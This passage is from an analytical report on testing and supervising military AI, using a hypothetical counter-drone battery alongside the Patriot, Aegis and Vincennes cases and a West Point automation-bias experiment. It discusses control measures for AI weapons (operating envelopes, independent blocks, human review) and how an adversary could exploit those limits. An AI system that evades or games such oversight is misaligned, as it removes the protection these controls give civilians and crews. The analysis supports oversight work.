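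The contrast with older systems is real but easy to overstate. ARI acknowledges that older systems have also caused tragic accidents. Engineers could know every line of a Patriot's code and still fail to foresee what would appear on its radar. The calculation for 2,995 trials requires the tests to resemble the classifier's use, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the classifier. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about untested conditions, and much weaker against a claim about one fixed classifier, a few kinds of aircraft and a limited area of sky.

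The sceptics have a stronger case against AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and remember earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents. For example, testers assume that they can sort behaviour into classes and try a sample from each, that they know the inputs in advance, that repeated trials come from the same stable process, and that a result stays valid until somebody announces a change. But an agent's memory of earlier work can change how it behaves, even if nobody has updated it.

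In one of their scenarios, a planning agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and the unit that screens the main force. The first move is harmless, but the second would expose the main force an hour before it is committed. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one. To judge the plan, the tester has to look at the whole sequence of steps and what the operation needs at that hour.

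This analysis doesn't apply to the battery. Richard and colleagues exclude classical machine learning from it, and the battery's image classifier has no memory, goals or choice of tools. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another. The Pentagon, though, is buying both kinds of system. When it launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but Richard and colleagues doubt that existing methods can support such a broad promise.

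### Narrower claims and staged tests

They answer the sceptics by recommending that developers claim less and show their reasoning in an assurance case, which engineers also call a safety case. It states a claim, gives the evidence for it, and argues why test evidence should hold in use. At the battery, the claim might be that the system mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 light aircraft, and the evidence might be 2,995 passes without an error at a desert test range. The argument would be that conditions at the range resemble those at the base. That argument fails if the base is on a foggy coast, even though the tests were honest and the arithmetic is right.

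Richard and colleagues think testers can still support several narrower kinds of claim about agents, if the methods mature:

- the agent works within a bounded mission, outside which nobody vouches for it;
- its whole sequence of steps was acceptable, as well as the final answer;
- separate software enforces certain limits while it runs;
- testers have measured how much its results vary from run to run.

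The separate limits may be the most useful of these for the battery. Engineers could add a simple program that blocks any shot above 300 metres, or at anything within a kilometre of an aircraft's transponder signal, whatever the classifier concludes. That program follows fixed rules, so testers can check it almost completely. An enemy could fake a transponder signal, and some light aircraft don't carry a transponder, but these weaknesses are different from the classifier's.

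Staged testing introduces realistic conditions gradually, while mistakes still do little harm. The air force could start with recordings, then fly drones and helicopters at a range, then install the battery at the base with its weapon disabled. After that it could let the battery recommend shots, and later fire by itself at night with the airspace closed. The air force would set a pass mark for each stage in advance and return the battery to the previous stage if it failed.

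Some evidence appears only once a system is in use, so Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field it as one that must be made repeatedly. They want test results to have expiry conditions and a named owner. The battery's statement might lapse after six months, after any change to the classifier, or when the enemy fields a new kind of drone. The battery would then go back to recommending shots until an officer renewed the statement. This suits frequently updated systems better than a single approval does, provided somebody has time to retest them.

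ARI would add a certification step before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to show that a system meets standards for robustness, oversight and explainability, and provide a model card, a standard document listing the tests performed, the training data, the known failure modes and the appropriate uses. The air force would then have much of its statement of the system's behaviour before paying for anything. But the certificate would cover only the version on offer at the time, and under Hegseth's 30-day target the base might soon be running a different one.

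With these methods, testers can answer most of the sceptics' objections about the battery, because its task is narrow and can be repeated thousands of times. For agents, the response to the sceptics is still largely a plan. Richard and colleagues worked from published documents and a dozen interviews and ran no experiments. They say classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems they describe.

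### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon has fewer people to check its weapons tests than it did in early 2025. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. The armed services run most tests themselves, and the office tells Congress and the defense secretary whether those tests were realistic and whether the weapon works.

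In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), he said they would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The cyber team got back to nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of its original 19. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, which GAO attributes to several factors.

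*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports former officials' view that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for familiar kinds of weapons, which the military services already know how to test. It is less reassuring for machine-learning software, where the hardest question is often whether the test resembled real use and a second opinion is most likely to help.

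GAO's findings suggest the loss is already noticeable. A critical letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the auditors as saying the cuts raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff told the auditors they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. Hegseth had also ended the office's contractor support, and for about two months staff couldn't use the central store of test data.

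Weapons on a faster route through the system get less of this scrutiny. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. A counter-drone battery that the air force wanted urgently could well take such a route. The Pentagon's separate office for the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

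The Pentagon's testing office used to publish an unclassified report every year on how major weapons had performed. By the end of July 2026 it had taken all the reports off its website. Members of Congress have demanded an explanation, as Terrill (2026) describes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Warren's office wants the reports restored and argues that the law requires an unclassified version. Without them, outsiders can't easily find out whether a major weapon did what its makers said it would.

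## Do limits on use hold in operation?

The battery's statement of expected behaviour applies only in the conditions the testers tried. Nobody knows how often the battery will mistake a helicopter for a drone in fog or when facing thirty drones. The operating envelope has to restrict the battery to the tested conditions. If the crew can't stay inside the envelope during a raid, they can't rely much on good test results to predict how the battery will behave.

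### What an envelope contains

Pentagon policy gives commanders little help in setting limits on the use of autonomous weapons. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, points out that Directive 3000.09 covers the development of these weapons in detail but offers little on when and where to use them. Its instruction to operators, to use a weapon with "appropriate care" and within the law, would apply to any weapon.

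Deveraux would have staffs complete a checklist before each mission, covering the engagement area, the weapon's flight path, how long it may operate without contact with a person, and which targets it may attack in each phase. Staffs would also state a tactical reason for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications. The UN expert group's 2023 report also mentions scale, which includes the number of engagements. If the weapon depends on a learned classifier, the limits on its use should also cover the weather, clutter (birds, buildings and anything else that confuses the sensors) and the civilians who may be present.

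A staff has to set these limits together, because the risk depends on how many things the weapon could mistake for a target. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. Suppose that every square mile contains one civilian lorry shaped somewhat like a launcher, and that the weapon misidentifies one such lorry in 1,000. The chance that it picks out at least one lorry as a target during a full search is 1 − 0.999^62, or about 6%. With ten lorries per square mile, the chance is about 46%.

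The Pentagon tested this weapon successfully but never fielded it, because Pentagon leaders worried about unintended engagements, especially if it searched a larger area or for a longer time. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have cost more, and the enemy could have attacked the link. The Navy did field CAPTOR, a deep-water mine, in 1979. It ignored surface ships and listened only for submarines, in a place with no civilian objects, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Most of its limits came from its sensors and the sea around it, so they didn't depend on a crew remembering a rule.

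Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, treats this history as evidence that the Pentagon is cautious with autonomous weapons. It is some evidence, but declining to field a weapon is easier than keeping a fielded one within its limits during a battle.

### Operational design domains, and why war is harder

Makers of automated cars have a similar concept, the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which a driving system can work. The engineering body SAE sorts such systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its domain but may signal the driver to take over. At Level 4, it has to handle its own failures within the domain, usually by stopping somewhere safe.

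Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible throughout. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how poorly drivers met that responsibility. In the first fatal US crash, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added alerts and checks through a software update, but by April 2024 regulators had opened an investigation into the update. Preventing Autopilot from engaging on unsuitable roads would enforce the limit on where it is used better than alerts do.

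Operating conditions are harder to limit in war than in driving. Road authorities paint lane markings to help drivers, whereas an enemy looks for the system's limits and exploits them. If the battery fires by itself only below 300 metres, the enemy has a reason to fly at 350. Civilians may also turn up where nobody expected them. Perhaps the biggest difference is that a car in trouble can pull over, while the battery may have no safe state to fall back on, because the base is exposed if it stops firing during a raid.

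### How Aegis and Patriot encode limits

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot can both fire at incoming aircraft and missiles without a person approving the shot. Their crews decide how much to automate. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' settings, which are roughly as follows.

| What the software does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Label each track as friend, unknown or hostile, and decide whether to fire |
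| Labels tracks | Identification friend or foe (IFF), identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification mode | Check the labels and decide whether to fire |
| Picks out threats | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Order each engagement |
| Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Set the parameters beforehand, and halt an engagement if necessary |

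To identify a track manually, operators use its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query used to check whether it is friendly. On Aegis, the crew can automate parts of this job by activating "doctrines", rules that the software follows. The IFF doctrine sends the radio query to anything in a chosen area. The identification doctrine labels tracks. The drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look like false returns, such as weather, from the display. The crew can activate these doctrines separately or together.

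The drop-track doctrine can hide a threat, although it sounds like the safest of the three because it cannot label anything hostile. It removes tracks from the screen, so an operator can't question them. If the counter-drone battery had a similar rule for birds, a slow drone that met the criteria would disappear before anyone could judge it.

In ordinary use, Aegis merges sensor data into a track, operators select a weapon, and software calculates when and where to intercept, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship systems command. Under the Auto-Special doctrine, no operator needs to act. People exercise most of their judgment beforehand, when they choose the parameters.

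The crew makes much of that choice on the ship. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for the manuals of ship combat systems, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automated reactions. It requires the manuals to help supervisors develop the ship's doctrine and to describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation, including in degraded conditions. Higher headquarters restrict the crew further through rules of engagement, airspace orders and weapons control statuses. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order; under "weapons tight", only at targets identified as hostile; and under "weapons free", at anything not identified as friendly.

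*Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, proposes putting autonomous weapons under the same statuses because we already trust commanders to set them for weapons that people operate. This is practical because crews know the statuses and a commander can change one with a single radio call. But a status has no time limit or minimum visibility, and "identified as hostile" means little if the classifier made the identification. Statuses would work better for choosing between envelopes that somebody has already written and tested. For the battery, "hold" could limit it to recommendations, and "tight" could allow automatic fire within its envelope.

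The Army and Navy have used their similar settings differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves a crew so little time. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Work notes that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area, but the option is useful only if someone knows they are there.

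Navy crews also enable the autonomous setting on their ships' close-in gun only under strict conditions and through a well-known protocol, according to *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), CSET's framework for decision support. The paper recommends similar rules for software that advises commanders.

### An envelope for the battery

For automatic fire, the air force could write the battery's envelope like this:

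- Targets: small drones of the types in the tests, and nothing else.
- Area: within 3 km of the base and below 300 metres, except over the village.
- Duration: one hour, after which the duty officer has to renew the approval.
- Number of engagements: 20 shots, followed by the same renewal.
- Weather and clutter: visibility of at least 4 km and no more than ten suspected drones at once.
- Civilians: air traffic control has closed the route, and no civil aircraft is within 5 km.
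- Communications: the crew has a working line to air traffic control and a working link to the weapon.

Automatic fire would switch off, and the battery would go back to recommending shots, as soon as any of the following happened:

- air traffic control reopened the route, or its line to the crew was dead for 30 seconds;
- a civil aircraft or a transponder signal appeared within 5 km;
- visibility fell below 4 km;
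- the hour or the 20 shots ran out.

If the operator's console lost its link to the weapon, the battery would hold fire. Any member of the crew could switch off automatic fire at any time, but only the duty officer could switch it back on, after checking every condition and signing the log. Switching off should be easier than switching on, because a crew member who notices a helicopter shouldn't have to persuade anyone before stopping automatic fire.

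Automatic fire does not switch off when an eleventh drone appears. Otherwise an enemy could disable it by sending more drones, leaving a single operator about six seconds for each. With the route closed and no civil aircraft nearby, the main risk of continuing is that the battery misses drones or wastes shots. The battery should therefore alert the duty officer and keep firing unless someone stops it. The air force then accepts untested performance, but it should make that decision before the raid and write it down.

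An enemy could exploit the other limits too. It could send 20 cheap decoys to use up the allowed shots, or broadcast a fake transponder signal to switch off automatic fire. A base that faces such an enemy every night might keep only the hard-coded block on shots within a kilometre of any transponder signal, and let the battery fire elsewhere. This would protect real helicopters less well, because one could be less than 20 seconds' flight from the edge of the firing area when the battery shoots.

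The crew also needs time to take over. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of the situation, and awareness kept improving up to about seven seconds. A drone covers 350 metres in seven seconds. The battery should therefore warn the crew a minute or so before the approved hour ends, so that they don't suddenly have to take over several unfamiliar tracks.

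Americans for Responsible Innovation uses this research to argue for a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal engagement. The law would exempt systems that shoot at incoming munitions and let commanders waive the delay when operations require it. The battery might well qualify for the exemption when it fires at an attack drone. But if the classifier has mistaken the air ambulance for an attack drone, the same mistake removes the delay in which someone might have noticed it.

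### How limits fail

Conditions can change while the crew continues to rely on the old tests. ARI cites Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in surveillance imagery. Its image-recognition software had learned from data from the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and users turned to Maven to monitor refugees, they found it wouldn't be useful, and the programme had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. This failure was fairly mild because people noticed it. If the air ambulance service near the battery bought a new model of helicopter, the crew might not find out until the classifier had mislabelled one.

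The refugee case also involved a change of task, because following families on a road is a different job from finding military equipment, even with the right pictures. Probasco and colleagues warn of a similar problem if a senior commander uses a language model meant to summarise reports for a trained intelligence officer. The commander may lack the background to notice missing indicators or invented facts. The researchers do not describe an incident in which this happened.

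Maven's official role has also grown. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to process drone footage, and a later version helps soldiers choose targets and send strike requests up the chain of command. This expansion seems to have been deliberate, so it isn't misuse. But Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover decision-support software, so giving such software a new task doesn't trigger a senior review, and somebody has to remember to write a new envelope for that task.

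ARI warns that a system may also leave its operating envelope without any sign. The closest well-documented military case is from 2003, when the Patriot air defense system misclassified coalition aircraft. An official review found that its software and displays were poorly suited to the mission.

The best protection for the battery is to write limits that can be checked without the classifier. A clock can show when the hour is over, an independent instrument can measure visibility, and air traffic control can confirm that the route is closed. No instrument measures whether a helicopter resembles the ones in the training data, so the envelope requires a closed route instead of relying on the classifier to recognise every civil aircraft.

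People may also loosen a rule under pressure or bypass it by accident. After Patriot's first shootdown of an allied jet in 2003, the Army ordered crews to keep launchers on standby so that firing would take another deliberate step. Before the second shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in preparation, and the system fired automatically. When a battery's crew turns on automatic fire, the system should never fire at tracks already on the screen until the duty officer has separately confirmed them.

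A base commander who is losing aircraft on the ground will also have a strong reason to raise the 300-metre ceiling. Forbidding this may not prevent it. The air force could test a second envelope in advance, with a 500-metre ceiling and a stricter requirement to prove that the airspace is empty. The commander would then not have to choose between obeying a limit that no longer works and improvising a new one.

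### Five remedies for commanders

Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations for decision support software, all of which concern people and organisations rather than the technology. These recommendations would also work for the battery.

The most basic requirement is that commanders should authorise use for a particular time, place and level of risk, and change or end that use when conditions change. Forces already do something close to this with special instructions and the controls on Aegis, Patriot and the close-in gun, so no new kind of authority is needed. But someone has to tell the commander promptly when conditions have changed.

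Under the framework, operators should also qualify through both classroom study and practice, and take examinations when the software supports lethal decisions. Probasco and colleagues describe the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's training programme as an early leader, but report no results from it. Deveraux proposes a formal Army qualification for operators of autonomous weapons. It would be modelled on the Army's course for joint fires observers, who help direct strikes, and would include evaluated missions in a simulator. Working the controls is the easier part of the job, so the battery's examination should include fog, a failed phone line and an unannounced helicopter.

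Qualified individuals can still make a poor team, so Probasco and colleagues want units certified repeatedly, using data from the software to show how well they use it. A Navy accident suggests that certification should cover units that work together. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command found that the ship had too few opportunities to train with the rest of its carrier group, that the group lacked cohesion, and that people on the cruiser had not challenged errors forcefully enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the investigation described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Certifying only the cruiser's crew would have missed some of these problems. Likewise, the battery's crew should be certified together with air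 traffic control and the helicopter units that use the base.

The exercises also have to surprise people. Filipoff argues in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that scripted training can hide a decline in technical skill, and that frequent software updates force crews to keep retraining. If a battery crew fails to switch off automatic fire in 10% of surprise situations, an exercise with five surprises would miss the problem 59% of the time (0.9^5). It would take 29 surprises without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the crew fails less than 10% of the time. A unit could spread these over several months if the software and most of the crew stayed the same, but monthly software updates would make that difficult.

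Probasco and colleagues also propose giving units a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who advises operators, passes on new research and reports incidents. Britain's senior officers for responsible AI have a similar role but work much further from the crew. In the United States, the Pentagon's central office for this work was so short of staff in early 2026 that an officer at a base might have had few people to call. Probasco and colleagues don't include the power to stop a system in their description of the role, but the officer at the battery should at least be able to switch off automatic fire, as any other crew member can.

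Their last recommendation is a central record of incidents and harms, with some reports made public. In April 2025 the Pentagon was still developing a process for documenting them, and the Senate's proposed repository had not become law by early December 2026. Work wants every unintended engagement against noncombatants investigated, but a useful record also needs near misses, which are far more common. Operators at a base beside a busy air route will see many more near misses than operators at a base beside a quiet one, who can learn that the classifier struggles with helicopters flying head-on only if the busy base reports it.

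## Do people who approve or supervise catch the machine's mistakes?

Even inside its operating envelope, the battery will sometimes label a helicopter as a drone. The operator who approves each shot, or who watches and can stop one, is supposed to catch that mistake. How well operators protect the air ambulance depends on how often they notice that the software is wrong. They can also overrule the software when it is right, which may let a drone through to the base.

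### Over-reliance and distrust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine when it is wrong. For example, the screen labels an air ambulance "drone", and the operator approves the shot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. If the classifier loses a drone behind some trees, an operator who relies on it won't look there. Requiring approval for each shot guards only against errors of commission, because the operator has nothing to approve when the software flags nothing.

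People make these errors even when they have plenty of time. In their 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system. The people who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

The opposite mistake is to reject a machine's output when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. If the battery has mistaken geese for drones all week, its operator may dismiss a real alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This may be why the military debate pays less attention to distrust, although a drone does the same damage whether the software missed it or the operator ignored the alert.

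### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main task was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles, and it did this well. According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

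Both shootdowns began when Patriot wrongly identified a missile. The fullest account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and studied the incidents for the Army. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, which crews were allowed to shoot in self-defence. Before the second shootdown, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot fired at it automatically after an officer's "ready" order, and the interceptor's seeker found the F-18 while searching for the missile.

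According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and an operator confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Their description doesn't fit Hawley's account of the F-18, so it probably refers to the Tornado. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't settle the question. Either way, people had a chance to stop both shots and did not. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

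The task force found three main shortfalls. One was that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. The same problem had appeared in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Another was that Patriot crews knew little about what other radars and headquarters could see. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion.

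The last shortfall was the way the Army operated Patriot, including its displays and software. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the war crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

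These numbers create the same problem as the battery's false alarms in a quiet month. Patriot engaged only 11 targets in that war, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. Across all 41,000 flights, those two shootdowns are about one in 20,000. An operator who had learned that the system was almost never wrong about aircraft could still be badly wrong to trust it when it recommended a shot.

Hawley blames the Army's success in the 1991 Gulf War for much of this. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a defender could accept more mistakes and had far fewer friendly aircraft to worry about. After Patriot used that mode against Iraqi Scuds, the Army became complacent, put less experienced people in the crews and trained them less. Hawley warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992. In 2004, one of the Army's investigators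 told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

The reaction to the shootdowns shows that too little trust in a system can be dangerous. After a Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. The rule might have let one through, but Iraq fired no more of them at the defended areas.

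### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used for both civil and military flights. Seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis radar had tracked the aircraft correctly from take-off. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew said and remembered.

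The first mistake was about the aircraft's identity. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor's console briefly showed a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he reported an F-14 to the rest of the team. The signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had pointed his instrument at the airfield and it did not follow the airliner automatically. Aegis recorded only the airliner's actual code. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to show he had heard, but the aircraft remained labelled an F-14.

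The second mistake is harder to explain. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet shortly before the captain fired. But in the last minute, the sailor who passed on the air picture began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats repeated the report without looking at the console in front of him. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had "no reason to doubt them". Several of the crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet and descending.

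Two medical officers who advised the investigation suggested an explanation called scenario fulfilment. Once people under stress are sure of what is happening, they may reject or misread data that don't fit. The *Vincennes* crew had heard warnings of an attack over the holiday weekend, knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and were getting no answer to their radio challenges. They may have seen the aircraft as descending because they expected an attacking F-14 to descend.

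Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted it, because the captain had first heard of a descent only 20 or 30 seconds before deciding and had many other reasons for suspicion. The investigating admiral concluded that a captain relying only on what Aegis showed might not have fired. The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had much the same data, and her captain judged the aircraft harmless after noting its altitude of 11,000 feet. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft wasn't flying towards his ship.

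Both of Kahn's papers say that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The Department of Defense investigation doesn't support this. Aegis had the right altitude and transponder code, but, as Crowe pointed out, nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out from the data. They believed one stray instrument reading, and then believed each other instead of checking the rest of the data. This isn't a clear case of people overruling a machine they distrusted.

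The Pentagon's first public account repeated the false descent and also placed the aircraft outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. The investigation found that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor. If the battery's crew shoots down the air ambulance, investigators will also need recordings of what the screens showed, because the crew may sincerely remember something else.

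### What the Army and Navy trained people to do

Before 2003, the Army trained Patriot crews to make a habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", a description quoted by Kahn and colleagues. The Army's own inquiry criticised this training for relying on "rote drills" instead of judgment. A crew could pass by performing the right steps in the right order. Such training works when the software's label is right, but it gives operators little practice in checking the label.

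The Navy relies more on its sailors' judgment, and its training material warns them that equipment can fail. But a sceptical crew still has to decide what to do when it isn't sure. A 1991 Navy manual says that if time is short and an aircraft's transponder hasn't sent the right reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual appeared after the *Vincennes* incident, so it doesn't show what that crew had learned, but it does show that a service can teach people to distrust their equipment and still have them shoot when they are unsure.

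These cases are weak evidence that the Army trusted its machine too much and the Navy too little, because they are only a few incidents fifteen years apart, with different threats and different amounts of stress. In both cases, though, a label entered the system early, from a sailor on the *Vincennes* and from software at the Patriot batteries, and the people who could have questioned it treated it as settled.

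Some naval officers worry more about the opposite error, trusting the machine too little. In *Trust in the Machine*, Navy commander Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea with Aegis set to wait for an operator's permission, as the Navy usually does in peacetime. Supersonic missiles arrive, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. Montgomery argues that peacetime training teaches sailors to trust human judgment over the machine, while surviving in war would require them to trust the machine. The scenario is fictional, but the timing problem is real, and a crew can't easily switch habits on the day a war starts. The battery's crew has to make that kind of switch whenever the air route opens or closes.

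### An experiment with West Point cadets

Accident investigations can't show how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because nobody investigates the mistakes that people catch. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under and from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

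Each participant had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. Participants did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. Participants gave an answer and then usually received advice. The experimenters said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

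The results for wrong AI advice come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to tell that the advice was wrong. The public switched to the wrong answer in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with a statistical model are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets' rate is based on just 20 mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

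Even 8.3% probably understates how many of the AI's mistakes went uncorrected. The study counted participants as following the advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so it left out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer. At the battery, an operator who had already made the same mistake as the classifier would still shoot down the helicopter.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% seems to include participants who had already chosen the right answer and so had nothing to change. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials. If all 229 trials counted as rejections were genuine, the cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe when they had got 77%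 of the practice rounds right on their own. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about over-reliance but very little about distrust.

Training may explain why the cadets did better, but so may other differences between them and the public. The public took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also got 77% right during practice, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The cadets still did better after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but the model can't adjust for everything that makes someone choose West Point. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

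Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference for the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust responds to evidence. That is encouraging, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the extra trust was misplaced in this experiment. A supplier's reassuring label could presumably have the same effect on a battery's crew.

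The task differs from combat in several ways:

- It took about 12 minutes, so nobody had to stay alert through a long, uneventful night.
- Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas the battery's operator sees the software's label first.
- Advice was wrong about half the time. A real classifier might be right hundreds of times in a row before its first mistake.
- Each participant worked alone, with no officer waiting, no shouting and no danger.
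- The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

Most of these differences would probably make combat operators less likely to catch mistakes than the cadets were, though fear of killing a friend might make them more careful. Other recent research on soldiers concerns their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow and a 2025 experiment by Lushenko with members of the US military. Some participants trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it. We can't tell from these opinions what someone will do with seven seconds to decide and a screen that shows "drone". Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so the evidence is still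 thin.

### When a reviewer makes things worse

We can still calculate how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose a machine sorts tracks into "hostile" and "harmless" and gets a share e of them wrong, say 5%. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors but also overrules a share o of the correct labels. The final error rate is then e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o.

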